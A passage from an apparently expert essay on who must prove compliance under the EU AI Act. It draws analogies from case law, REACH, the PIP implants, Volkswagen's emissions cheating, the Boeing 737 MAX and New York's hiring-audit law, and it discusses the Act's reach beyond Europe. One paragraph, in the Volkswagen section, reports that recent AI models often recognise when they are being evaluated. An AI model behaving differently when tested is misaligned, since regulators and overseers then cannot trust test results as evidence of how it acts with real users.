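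Biondi would require arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". Schrepel points out that this is less than near-certainty but more than ByteDance wanted, since ByteDance thought doubts should be enough. He searched 1,061 judgments for the phrase "high degree of plausibility" and found it only in the ByteDance case. He argues that in competition law, the authority would carry the burden of proof and the company could bring evidence later, even in court.

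The timing rule could hurt AI developers more than it hurt ByteDance. On Biondi's reading, a company must submit all its rebuttal evidence with its notification. ByteDance was arguing about an app that had been running for years, but an AI developer notifies the Commission around the start of training, before anyone can test the model. If the Court of Justice adopts Biondi's reading and later applies it to Article 52, the Lyon developer would have to rely on forecasts to prove its case. Good results after training might come too late, because a provider in its position has no right to ask for a reassessment.

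The DMA is more lenient in another respect. A company with compelling arguments gets a market investigation, in which the Commission has to examine the case more closely before it decides. Article 52 of the AI Act has no such second stage. The Commission has to reject a provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated "and" the provider was unable to demonstrate the absence of systemic risk. A provider with solid but inconclusive evidence could argue from that "and" that only one of the two conditions for rejection is met. The argument would probably fail, because the preceding paragraph of Article 52 describes sufficiently substantiated arguments as ones that demonstrate the absence of such risk.

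Since no fine follows from losing this argument, it is easier to defend a rule that favours the regulator in doubtful cases.

### Whether a duty to demonstrate is a duty to prove

The AI Act uses "demonstrate" in several places, including the rules on technical files and on developers who do not follow the Code. The word could mean only that a provider must hand over honest and complete evidence. It could also mean that a provider is in breach if its evidence leaves open whether it complies, which would move the burden of persuasion to the provider almost everywhere.

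The Court of Justice of the European Union has read similar wording in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) rather strictly. In July 2019 the media reported that attackers had broken into the computers of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite, and that the personal data of millions of people was on the internet (Court of Justice press release, *Cybercrime*, 2023). One of them, called VB in the judgment, sued the agency over the fear that somebody would misuse the data (C-340/21).

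The Court held that the break-in did not by itself prove that the agency's security was inadequate, because such a rule would deprive the agency of any chance to present evidence (European Law Blog, 2024). But the agency had to prove that its security was appropriate, because the GDPR requires whoever controls personal data to be able to demonstrate compliance. If the evidence was inconclusive, VB would win on that point. According to a summary by ICLR, a publisher of law reports, the Court treated this burden of proof as a rule of general application. An expert's report is neither always necessary nor always sufficient as proof (Clifford Chance, 2023), so a favourable outside evaluation might not be enough for an AI provider to prove compliance.

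The case was a claim for damages. Nine days earlier, the Court had ruled on fines in *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21, 2023). Berlin's data protection authority had fined a property company more than €14 million for keeping tenants' data longer than necessary. The Court held that an authority may impose such a fine only where it is established that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The authority need not identify a guilty manager, and not knowing the law is no defence if the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement.

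Article 101 of the AI Act also makes fault a condition for fining model providers. For high-risk systems, Article 99 lists intention and negligence only among the factors for setting the fine. The GDPR has similar wording, but the Court still made fault a precondition. A Belgian authority would therefore probably have to show fault to fine the Ghent company.

Article 48 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds a further limit. Anyone who has been charged is presumed innocent until proved guilty, and the Court applies this to companies facing large administrative fines. In *E.ON Energie* (C-89/11 P, 2012), Commission officials sealed a room at the energy company's offices overnight during a surprise inspection, and in the morning the seal showed signs of tampering. The Commission fined E.ON €38 million. E.ON suggested, among other things, that a cleaning product had affected the seal.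 The Court confirmed that any remaining doubt must benefit the company. But once the Commission had evidence that would normally be enough to prove the breach, E.ON had to prove the alternative explanation it relied on, and it couldn't.

A report with no biological section likewise gives the Commission enough evidence to fine the Lyon developer, unless the developer can produce an assessment it filed elsewhere.

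Suppose a more careful competitor ran the same exercise with 60 volunteers before release, got 11 against 8, reported this accurately and added a filter for biological questions. On the strict reading, it has still not demonstrated that the risk is acceptable. The Commission might say so when it assesses the company's methods, and ask for better ones. A fine would be much harder to justify, because it is difficult to call a company negligent for running a reasonable test that gave an unclear result. The fault requirement would protect providers that produce honest but inconclusive evidence, but not those that produce none.

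The Ghent company's ranking tool raises the same issue at national level. Suppose its file has a bias test by sex but nothing on age. The Belgian authority reruns the test and finds that the tool shortlists applicants over 50 less often, by 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of 5. Because the gap is within the margin of error, the authority can't find that the tool discriminates by age. But Article 79, as given on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* page, requires the authority to check a system against "all the requirements and obligations" of the Act. The authority could find that the company neglected to examine its data for an obvious bias and order it to fix that within 15 working days, without deciding whether the tool discriminates. If the company had no technical file at all, Article 83 would let the authority act on that alone.

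No court appears to have ruled on how the AI Act allocates the burden of proof. The Commission's powers over models are four months old, and most of the high-risk rules don't apply yet. The first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice, a Hungarian publisher's suit against Google over the Gemini chatbot, concerns the rights of press publishers (Schrepel, *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, 2026). The rulings on data protection, platforms and competition are therefore analogies, and a court could decide that "demonstrate" means something weaker in a product-safety law.

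### Questions a company may refuse to answer

A duty to produce evidence can conflict with the right not to incriminate oneself. The leading case is *Orkem* (374/87, 1989), in which the Commission suspected a French chemical company of taking part in a cartel and sent it questions. The Court held that a company must hand over documents and answer factual questions, even if these help to prove its guilt. But the Commission may not compel answers that would amount to admitting an infringement, because it has to prove the infringement itself. The Court struck out some of the questions for that reason.

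If the same limits apply under the AI Act, as seems likely, the Commission can ask the Lyon developer which biological tests it ran, when it ran them, and who decided to leave the section out. It can also demand the staff messages about that decision. It can't force the developer to answer "Did you skip the tests because you knew that the model would fail?", but the messages may well show the reason anyway. A developer that must write down its risk decisions produces a good deal of the evidence against itself, and *Orkem* offers little protection for documents that already exist.

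The Commission's power to collect such documents in bulk is still disputed. Meta challenged competition decisions that required it to hand over internal documents containing certain search terms. The General Court upheld the decisions, and in February 2026 an advocate general proposed dismissing Meta's appeals, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026).

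Individuals have a stronger right to silence than companies. In *DB v Consob* (C-481/19, 2021), the Court held that a person under investigation for insider dealing could stay silent if their answers might lead to a sanction of a criminal nature. This makes little difference to model providers, which are nearly all companies.

### Why the red lines carry no such duty

The duty to demonstrate compliance applies to products that the Act allows. A company has nothing to file in advance for the practices banned in Article 5, and an authority that suspects a breach has to prove it. The unofficial guide *Chapter II* notes that no assessment or documentation can make a banned practice lawful. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that each suspected case must be assessed individually.

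A firm might sell call centres a tool that scores how their staff sound on the telephone. The Act bans AI that infers employees' emotions, except for medical and safety uses, but recital 18 does not count tiredness as an emotion. The firm says its tool measures tiredness. The authority suspects that it detects irritation, but the authority's tests are consistent with both explanations. The authority loses because it has to prove the violation, even though the maximum fine would have been 7 percent of turnover, more than twice the maximum for the Lyon developer's missing risk assessment.

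It seems backwards that the most harmful uses come with the weakest duty to produce evidence. One reason is that a general duty to prove compliance with Article 5 would fall on every company that makes or uses AI. Even the maker of a spam filter would have to document that the filter does not score citizens' social behaviour, and most of that paperwork would be worthless. Another reason is that the heavier the penalty, the harder it is to reconcile the presumption of innocence with a rule that an accused company loses in case of doubt.

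The high-risk rules will fill part of the gap. Monitoring employees' performance is a listed high-risk use, so from December 2027 the call-centre firm will need a technical file that states what its tool measures and how the firm tested it. The authority can ask for that file and use it to prove a breach of the ban. The high-risk rules won't help the authority with banned products unlike anything on the high-risk list, or with a company that hides what it sells.

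### The 2026 bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material

The bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 come closer to a duty to demonstrate. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban applies to companies that sell AI capable of producing such material if that is the system's purpose, or if the system can foreseeably and reproducibly produce it without significant technical changes and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent it.

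An ordinary image generator can therefore be legal or illegal depending on how good its safeguards are. Suppose an authority sends a generator 500 prohibited requests and gets 10 prohibited images, a rate of 2 percent. The maker has records of 20,000 test requests, 12 of which produced prohibited images, a rate of 0.06 percent. The two sides disagree about whose requests are more realistic. Under Article 5, the lack of adequate safeguards is part of the breach, so the authority has to prove it and loses if the question stays open.

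By contrast, the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) consider safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. A judge who takes "demonstrably" seriously would expect the maker to show that its safeguards meet this standard. For systems whose purpose is to produce intimate images of real people, the recitals also expect reliable means of collecting and demonstrating those people's consent. Testing a safeguard against child abuse material can mean trying to produce some, so the recitals say that the ban should not stop tests of whether a system complies where national law provides a defence for legitimate activity.

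The new bans weaken the contrast with the high-risk rules but don't remove it. Judges can use a recital to interpret an article, but a recital cannot create a duty that the article leaves out. An image company with no test records has committed no separate offence under Article 5, whereas the Lyon developer breaks the law simply by having no assessment. A sensible company will keep the records anyway, to have evidence if an authority's test goes badly. According to the recitals, some penalties for these bans may be criminal in nature, which makes it even less likely that a court would convict a company merely for failing to prove its innocence.

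### Lawsuits by injured people

Regulators' cases don't compensate people who are injured. The new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 lets them claim compensation and comes closer to a true reversal of the burden of proof. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product.

Suppose a diabetic patient in Porto uses an app that recommends insulin doses. The app recommends 14 units when the right dose is 4, and the patient ends up in hospital. Under the previous directive, from 1985, the patient has to prove the injury, the defect in the app and the causal link between them, but the evidence about the defect is on the maker's computers.

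The new directive keeps that starting point and then changes who holds the evidence. Under Article 9, if the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if any of these applies:

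- the maker fails to disclose the evidence;
- the patient shows that the app broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- the patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, for instance because the technology is complex. The maker may rebut each of these presumptions, but it loses if the evidence remains inconclusive, so the burden of persuasion does shift to the maker.

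The AI Act will affect these cases. Its rules for AI in medical devices, which start in August 2028, are the kind of safety rules that Article 10 refers to, so a breach of them could help the patient establish a defect. The maker's technical file for regulators would be an obvious document to request. A maker with no file could face a fine from the regulator and find it much harder to defend itself in court.

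The directive compensates only certain kinds of harm, including death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A job applicant whom the Ghent tool ranked unfairly could not claim under the directive, because it does not cover discrimination alone.

A second law might have helped that applicant. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a provider's or user's fault had led to the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew the proposal that year.

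The applicant can still sue the employer under discrimination law, where EU courts have reversed the burden of proof for decades. In *Danfoss* (109/88, 1989), women earned less on average under a pay system that employees could not understand, and the Court of Justice made the employer prove that the system did not discriminate. EU directives now apply this rule more widely. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none.

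Those facts are hard to get. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), a company had twice rejected an engineer without an interview, and she wanted to know whom it had hired instead. The Court held that she had no right to be told, although a national court could count the company's refusal to give any information against it. Article 86 of the AI Act will let an applicant ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision, but it gives no right to the Ghent company's test reports, which record that an early version favoured men.

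## Has making companies prove their own compliance worked?

The rules for tools like the Ghent company's start in December 2027, so nobody knows yet how many technical files will pass an authority's inspection. But older laws have for years required evidence of compliance from the companies they regulate, including makers of chemicals, medical devices, cars and aircraft, and New York City employers that use hiring software. Some of these laws slowly improved the evidence, while others let through dangerous products whose paperwork was in order.

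### Chemicals: "no data, no market"

Until the EU's chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007, authorities generally had to suspect a problem before they could demand tests on a chemical already on sale. Now a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and submit data on its hazards and safe use. Larger volumes require more tests. The article that bans unregistered substances is titled "No data, no market".

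ECHA checks that each file is complete before it issues a registration number, but it examines the quality of the data later, and only in some files. *Evaluation under REACH* (2018), ECHA's review of the first ten years, reports at least one deficiency in 69 percent of the 1,350 files checked for substances above 1,000 tonnes a year, and in 77 percent of the 430 files checked for substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes.

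Those shares exaggerate the problem, because ECHA mostly chose files that its screening had already flagged for a possible gap. But when two German federal institutes studied high-volume chemicals as a group, they found that only 31 percent had compliant registrations, according to the Food Packaging Forum. Not all the others were clear breaches, since the institutes could not reach a verdict on some files where companies had replaced a standard test with other evidence.

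Such replacements are legal if the company can justify them. A company that sells 400 tonnes of a solvent a year might skip the study of effects on unborn animals, submit one on a similar solvent and argue that the results carry over. This spares animals, and the argument may be right, but only a toxicologist can tell whether it is. Among the health data, ECHA most often found gaps in studies of effects on unborn animals. The AI Act's Code of Practice uses a similar comparison to excuse some models from outside evaluation.

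Compliance improves once the agency has reviewed a file and objected. In 2017 ECHA finished 327 follow-up reviews, which covered tests that companies had proposed themselves as well as gaps the agency had found. Of the 756 data points at issue, 639, or 85 percent, now met the requirements. For most of the rest, ECHA issued a formal statement of non-compliance, which leaves enforcement to national authorities. The process takes years, and the company can usually keep selling in the meantime, so "no data, no market" overstates how strict the procedure is.

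In 2019 the EU raised the share of files that ECHA must check from 5 to 20 percent, JD Supra reports. By the end of 2024 the agency had checked 23 percent of all files, and 34 percent of those for substances above 100 tonnes, according to the National Law Review. ECHA's *Five years on* (2026) reports that files have improved but many substances still await a full evaluation. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) lists poor data and late updates as remaining problems. After nearly two decades REACH is a partial success, and much of that success is due to ECHA having several hundred staff who can read a toxicology study.

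### PIP and its certifier

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants, which needed a certificate from a notified body before sale. PIP chose and paid the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, and had to show TÜV that its design met the requirements and that its quality system worked. TÜV audited the factory, but PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid its use of cheap industrial silicone in many of the implants. French inspectors established this in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually many ruptures. Common estimates put the number of women with PIP implants at about 300,000.

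Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP breast implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV, the notified body, for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company was not using approved silicone. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. It had to take all necessary steps only once it had evidence that a device might not comply.

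This is circular, because a certifier that doesn't look at invoices or implants is unlikely to find such evidence. The Court did hold that certification exists to protect patients, but it left the certifier's liability to national law, and national courts disagreed. A court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013 whether or not PIP had deceived it, while the German courts that had ruled by then did not (National Law Review, *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*). Van Leeuwen (2017), in *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance*, takes these lawsuits as evidence of how hard it is to connect the EU's system of approval before sale to liability for defective products.

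The EU still requires medical device manufacturers to prove their own compliance, but it has tightened the checks on them. Since 2021, its medical device law has required notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples when they do.

### Volkswagen's software and the road tests that followed

A carmaker that gets a type of car approved in one EU member state can sell it in all of them. In the years before 2015, the carmaker had to show that a sample car stayed within the emission limits while running on rollers in a laboratory, following a published sequence of speeds. A technical service paid by the carmaker carried out or witnessed the test.

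Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software ran the exhaust cleaning at full strength only during a test. It detected tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University drove a few diesel cars fitted with portable measuring equipment on ordinary roads in the western United States. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. American regulators pressed the company for an explanation, and in September 2015 it admitted the cheating. It had put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

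European authorities had a warning in 2011, when the Commission's own research centre published road measurements in which diesel cars emitted several times the legal limit. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that no member state had looked for software of this kind. The approval files were in order even for cars that contained the forbidden software.

Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass a test on the road as well as on rollers. Since September 2020, each member state must also check cars already on sale. It must make at least one check for every 40,000 vehicles newly registered in the previous year, and never fewer than five, so a country with 2.8 million registrations must make about 70. The Commission can also test cars itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules.

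Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to recognise a test, but recent AI models often recognise one unprompted, which makes test results weaker proof of compliance. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation of its behaviour in 96 percent of cases.

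### Boeing's 737 MAX and delegated certification

An American aircraft maker must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new design is safe. The FAA has long let some of the maker's employees approve parts of the evidence on the agency's behalf, although the maker still pays their salaries. For the 737 MAX, the FAA first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation.

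The MAX had new software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down if that sensor indicated that the aircraft was pointing too steeply upwards. During flight testing, Boeing raised the distance that MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one go from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but some FAA specialists kept working from documents with the lower figure. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. Investigators for a US House of Representatives committee later learned that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic, and that Boeing had not told the FAA.

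In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and 346 people died.

The House committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39 percent of respondents who did certification work for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA the final say over which employees may do this work. It also barred the agency from delegating the review of critical systems until it has checked the maker's assumptions about how pilots will react.

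Delegation alone does not explain the crashes. The FAA also used it from early 2009 to April 2018, a period in which no passenger died in an accident on a scheduled US airline. But the aviation industry is unusually well placed to learn from its mistakes, because crashes are public and investigators publish the causes. When a recruitment tool marks down older applicants, no comparable event reveals the problem.

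### New York's hiring law

The closest precedent in AI is New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring decisions must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool favours people of each sex and ethnic group. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but the New York law sets no minimum.

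Each employer judges for itself whether the law covers it. Under the city's rules, a tool counts if its output is the only factor, outweighs every other criterion, or overrides a human conclusion. The law applies, for example, if an employer gives the tool's score 40 percent of the weight and an interview and a work sample 30 percent each. If the score counts for 30 percent and the other two for 35 percent each, the law does not apply, even though the software is the same.

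*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes how 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The researchers did not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. A missing report may mean that the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool is out of scope, or is hiding an unflattering audit, and an outsider cannot tell which. They call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 thought the law did not apply to them. The published results look suspiciously good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market score below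 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, which covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. Many of these audits lacked data on applicants' sex or ethnicity. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, while another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would drop to 45 of 140 and the ratio to 0.64. That is the worst case, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often push a tool's ratio below the threshold.

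The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main figures. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. When the state auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

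The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. It had reason to be cautious about the lack of evidence, since it had reviewed only companies that had published something. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why so few people complained or to set up a way of finding violations without complaints. The outlook for enforcement has since improved. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner known for tough enforcement, a larger budget and a new research division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

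### How the AI Act measures up

In the PIP, Volkswagen and New York cases, people outside the company found the problems without starting from the company's file. French inspectors examined PIP's factory, engineers drove Volkswagen's cars, and students in the New York case searched websites. Nobody outside Boeing did the equivalent for the 737 MAX in time.

The AI Act allows this kind of independent re-testing but seldom requires it. For most listed high-risk uses, no outsider examines the system before sale. The staff in Ghent who sign off their own tool answer only to their employer, whereas Boeing's delegated employees had a formal duty to the FAA. After sale, authorities can rerun a provider's tests on the provider's data. The AI Office may test general-purpose models for compliance only after finding the developer's written answers insufficient, and Volkswagen's written answers would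 have seemed sufficient. The Office can test without that finding only when it is investigating systemic risks from the most advanced models.

Where notified bodies are involved, the Act requires them to audit the provider's quality system periodically and lets them run extra tests. It doesn't require the surprise visits that the EU prescribed for medical devices after PIP, although national authorities can inspect unannounced under general market surveillance law. Notified bodies that neglect their duties under the Act face the same maximum fines as providers, which gives them a more direct incentive than the lawsuits that Schmitt and other patients had to bring.

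The car rules and REACH both set a minimum number of checks after sale, but the AI Act sets none, so an authority with a tight budget could open no files for a year without breaking the Act. Checks on software also go out of date sooner than checks on cars, because a provider can change a model every few weeks, while a car changes little after it leaves the factory. If models behave differently under test, the nearest thing to a road test is a record of what the system did for real users. The automatic logs of high-risk systems could provide that record, if an authority asks for them before the six-month retention period ends.

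The Act improves on its predecessors most in its penalties. In New York the maximum is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and an employer that publishes a bad audit may give applicants' lawyers evidence for a much more expensive discrimination case. Some employers evidently decided that the fine was the smaller risk. Under the AI Act, a model provider faces the same maximum fine for hiding evidence as for the breach itself, and its file stays confidential. This removes much of the reason to hide a bad result, but providers may still be tempted to avoid bad results by testing less.

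The fines matter only if somebody notices the fault, and the AI Office has far fewer people per company to do that than the FAA had for Boeing. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work. The AI Office has about one evaluator for each company it wrote to in August. National authorities will also need people who can judge a bias test the way ECHA's toxicologists judge an animal study. Hiring alone won't be enough. New York's department had a workbook for investigating such cases and could consult a city technology office, but it used neither when it reviewed the 32 companies.

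Supporters of the approach have a good answer to much of this. Even a flawed file is a record, and without the duty to file, authorities would have no claims to disprove. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 to charges that included using false statements about compliance to import cars, and it paid $2.8 billion in criminal penalties. Boeing accepted responsibility in 2021 for two of its pilots deceiving the FAA about MCAS. ECHA could demand missing studies because the gaps were visible in the files, and Gerchick and colleagues could compare 116 audits because the law required their publication.

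The evidence is strongest that making companies prove their own compliance helps authorities punish violations and get files corrected. The evidence that it prevents harm is weaker, since both prosecutions came after the harm. The approach also depends on a file existing, and the New York employers that decided the law did not apply to them left nothing to compare. A provider that exempts its own system under Article 6(3) must at least register it, so a Belgian inspector could sort the register by the exemption claimed and start with the recruitment tools.

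## Can the duty spread beyond Europe through access to the EU market?

A Toronto company selling a recruitment tool much like the one from Ghent would have the same duties under Article 2 of the Act if it had a single customer in Lisbon. This would be true even if the tool never left a Canadian server, because the Lisbon employer would use its rankings. The duties would apply even though Canada has not agreed to them.

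Articles 22 and 54 require foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, which makes them somewhat easier to oversee from a distance. For a general-purpose model, the representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on a reasoned request. Open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless they pose systemic risk. A representative who resigns because the provider seems to be breaking the Act must tell the Office why, which is valuable information for a regulator with so few evaluators.

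The Act also puts pressure on firms it does not bind. A company in Nairobi that labels CVs for the Toronto firm may have no duties under the Act, but its customer needs to know how it did the work and can drop it without a regulator getting involved. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study covering four African countries, distinguishes this "contractual exposure" from legal duties.

### One file for several markets

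Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. In its de facto form, companies apply EU rules worldwide because that suits them. In its de jure form, other governments copy the rules into their own law.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, treat the company's choice as a comparison of profits outside the EU. A company that has already paid for an EU version will sell it everywhere if

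Rc − Vc > Rn − Vn − F − D

Rc and Rn are the developer's revenues outside the EU from a compliant and a non-compliant version, and Vc and Vn are the running costs of complying with the rules for each version. F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules with a separate product, and D is the cost of maintaining two products.

Suppose the Toronto company could earn €30 million outside the EU by selling a separate version there. After €0.1 million in running costs, €0.2 million in fixed costs and €1.2 million for a second team of engineers, it would keep €28.5 million. Selling the EU version there instead would bring in slightly less, €29.4 million, because a few customers dislike the extra review steps. That version would cost €0.5 million to run, leaving €28.9 million, so the company would sell it everywhere. If the review steps drove away a tenth of its customers outside the EU,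 the EU version would leave €26.5 million and the company would build two versions.

When a requirement affects how developers train a system, they have a reason to make one version for all markets, because training twice is expensive. But a notice that tells people they are talking to a chatbot is easy to switch on for Europe alone. Documentation is the cheapest to reuse, because sending a finished test report to another country costs almost nothing.

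But the de facto effect spreads only part of what the Act requires. The Toronto company may run the same bias test for its customers in Brazil, but a Brazilian authority still has no right to see the report. Under Article 78, the Commission may share confidential information with foreign regulators only if they have agreed to protect it. Christoph argues that other regulators could build on the EU's work if it produced "portable compliance information". Without such arrangements, the de facto effect spreads good record-keeping but not the duty to show the records to regulators.

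Developers want to reuse their compliance work. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor to treat companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice as compliant with the state's planned rules. California did not write this into its law, although a developer's safety framework for the EU covers much of what the state requires. The overlap is closer within the United States, where New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

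The best-known figures on the AI Act's reach are weak evidence that its influence has spread beyond Europe. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Only 13 percent had any AI governance framework, 53 percent of those cited the Act, and 47 percent of the companies citing it had their headquarters outside the EU. That comes to roughly 96 companies, or 3 percent of the sample. Many of them presumably sell in Europe, in which case the Act binds them anyway. Citing a law in an annual report also doesn't show that a company follows it.

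### Products withheld or changed for Europe

In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal Llama models, which read images as well as text, from the EU, and blamed the unpredictable regulatory environment there. When Llama 3.2 came out that September, its licence gave people and companies based in the EU no rights to the image-reading versions, though Europeans could still use products that others built on them. The Chinese company Tencent excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea from the licences of several of its Hunyuan models.

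Other companies delayed or limited their products. Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features off iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, citing the Digital Markets Act. Meta's AI assistant reached Europe in March 2025, about a year and a half after its American launch, and at first offered only text chat.

This is only indirect evidence about the AI Act, because it all happened before the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the companies were mostly concerned with other laws, such as data protection. It does show that treating the EU separately is practical for AI. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a contributor's opinion piece in The Brussels Times, describes American firms doing the same under earlier EU laws, but predicts that most will find it simpler to adopt the Act as a global benchmark.

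The Commission's guidelines place the burden of such exclusions on European businesses. If a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider. The Ghent company would then have to document training it never saw, so it would be wise to choose a different model.

### The 2022 forecast and what happened

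Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast before ChatGPT was released, using the Commission's first draft of the Act. They assessed different groups of rules separately and expected both forms of the Brussels effect for parts of the Act.

| Forecast in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies will probably apply the high-risk rules abroad for medical devices, and perhaps for hiring tools | Nobody can tell yet, as the rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
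| Some developers of foundation models (now general-purpose models) may follow EU rules worldwide | Partly right, though California now requires similar documents |
| The bans will probably not spread through companies | No clear sign that they have |
| Other governments will copy parts of the Act, above all its requirements for risky systems | A few have |
| China is likelier than the US to copy | China has built its own system |
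| The US federal government will probably not copy, but states might | Right so far, with a setback in Colorado |

Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident in their forecast for high-risk systems, but the EU's delay has made it untestable. They had counted on the EU's skill at writing workable rules, which makes compliance cheaper and more attractive abroad, and their argument did not allow for late standards.

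Vietnam has come closest to copying the EU's Act. Its AI law, in force since March 2026, sorts systems by risk and requires a conformity assessment for the riskiest. South Korea borrowed the special category for uses like hiring and lending. Canada's bill died when its Parliament closed the session in January 2025, and Brazil's Senate passed a risk-based bill in December 2024. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* presents Canada and Brazil as the major economies that moved closest to the EU's model, and finds few others.

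In 2024, Colorado passed the closest American equivalent to the EU's high-risk rules. Its governor signed a replacement based mainly on notices in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

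*Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) argues that the effect is less apparent for AI than it was for online shopping and social media. I think that is right for governments but premature for companies, since most of the rules that companies might export don't apply yet. There are also reasons not to want every country to copy the Act. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports concerns that EU-style laws may not fit countries with different economies, norms and enforcement capacity. A country that requires technical files but has no staff who can assess them gains little beyond the paperwork.

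### What happened with REACH

REACH, the EU's chemicals law, is a good test because it rests on the same idea and has had nearly twenty years to spread. South Korea's version took effect in 2015, and Turkey adopted one in 2017. The UK kept REACH as national law when it left the EU. China's 2010 rules, nicknamed "China REACH", draw on it but require companies to register only substances new to the Chinese market. The United States reformed its chemicals law in 2016 without copying REACH's central rule. Its regulator must now review new chemicals before sale, but companies don't have to submit a standard set of tests.

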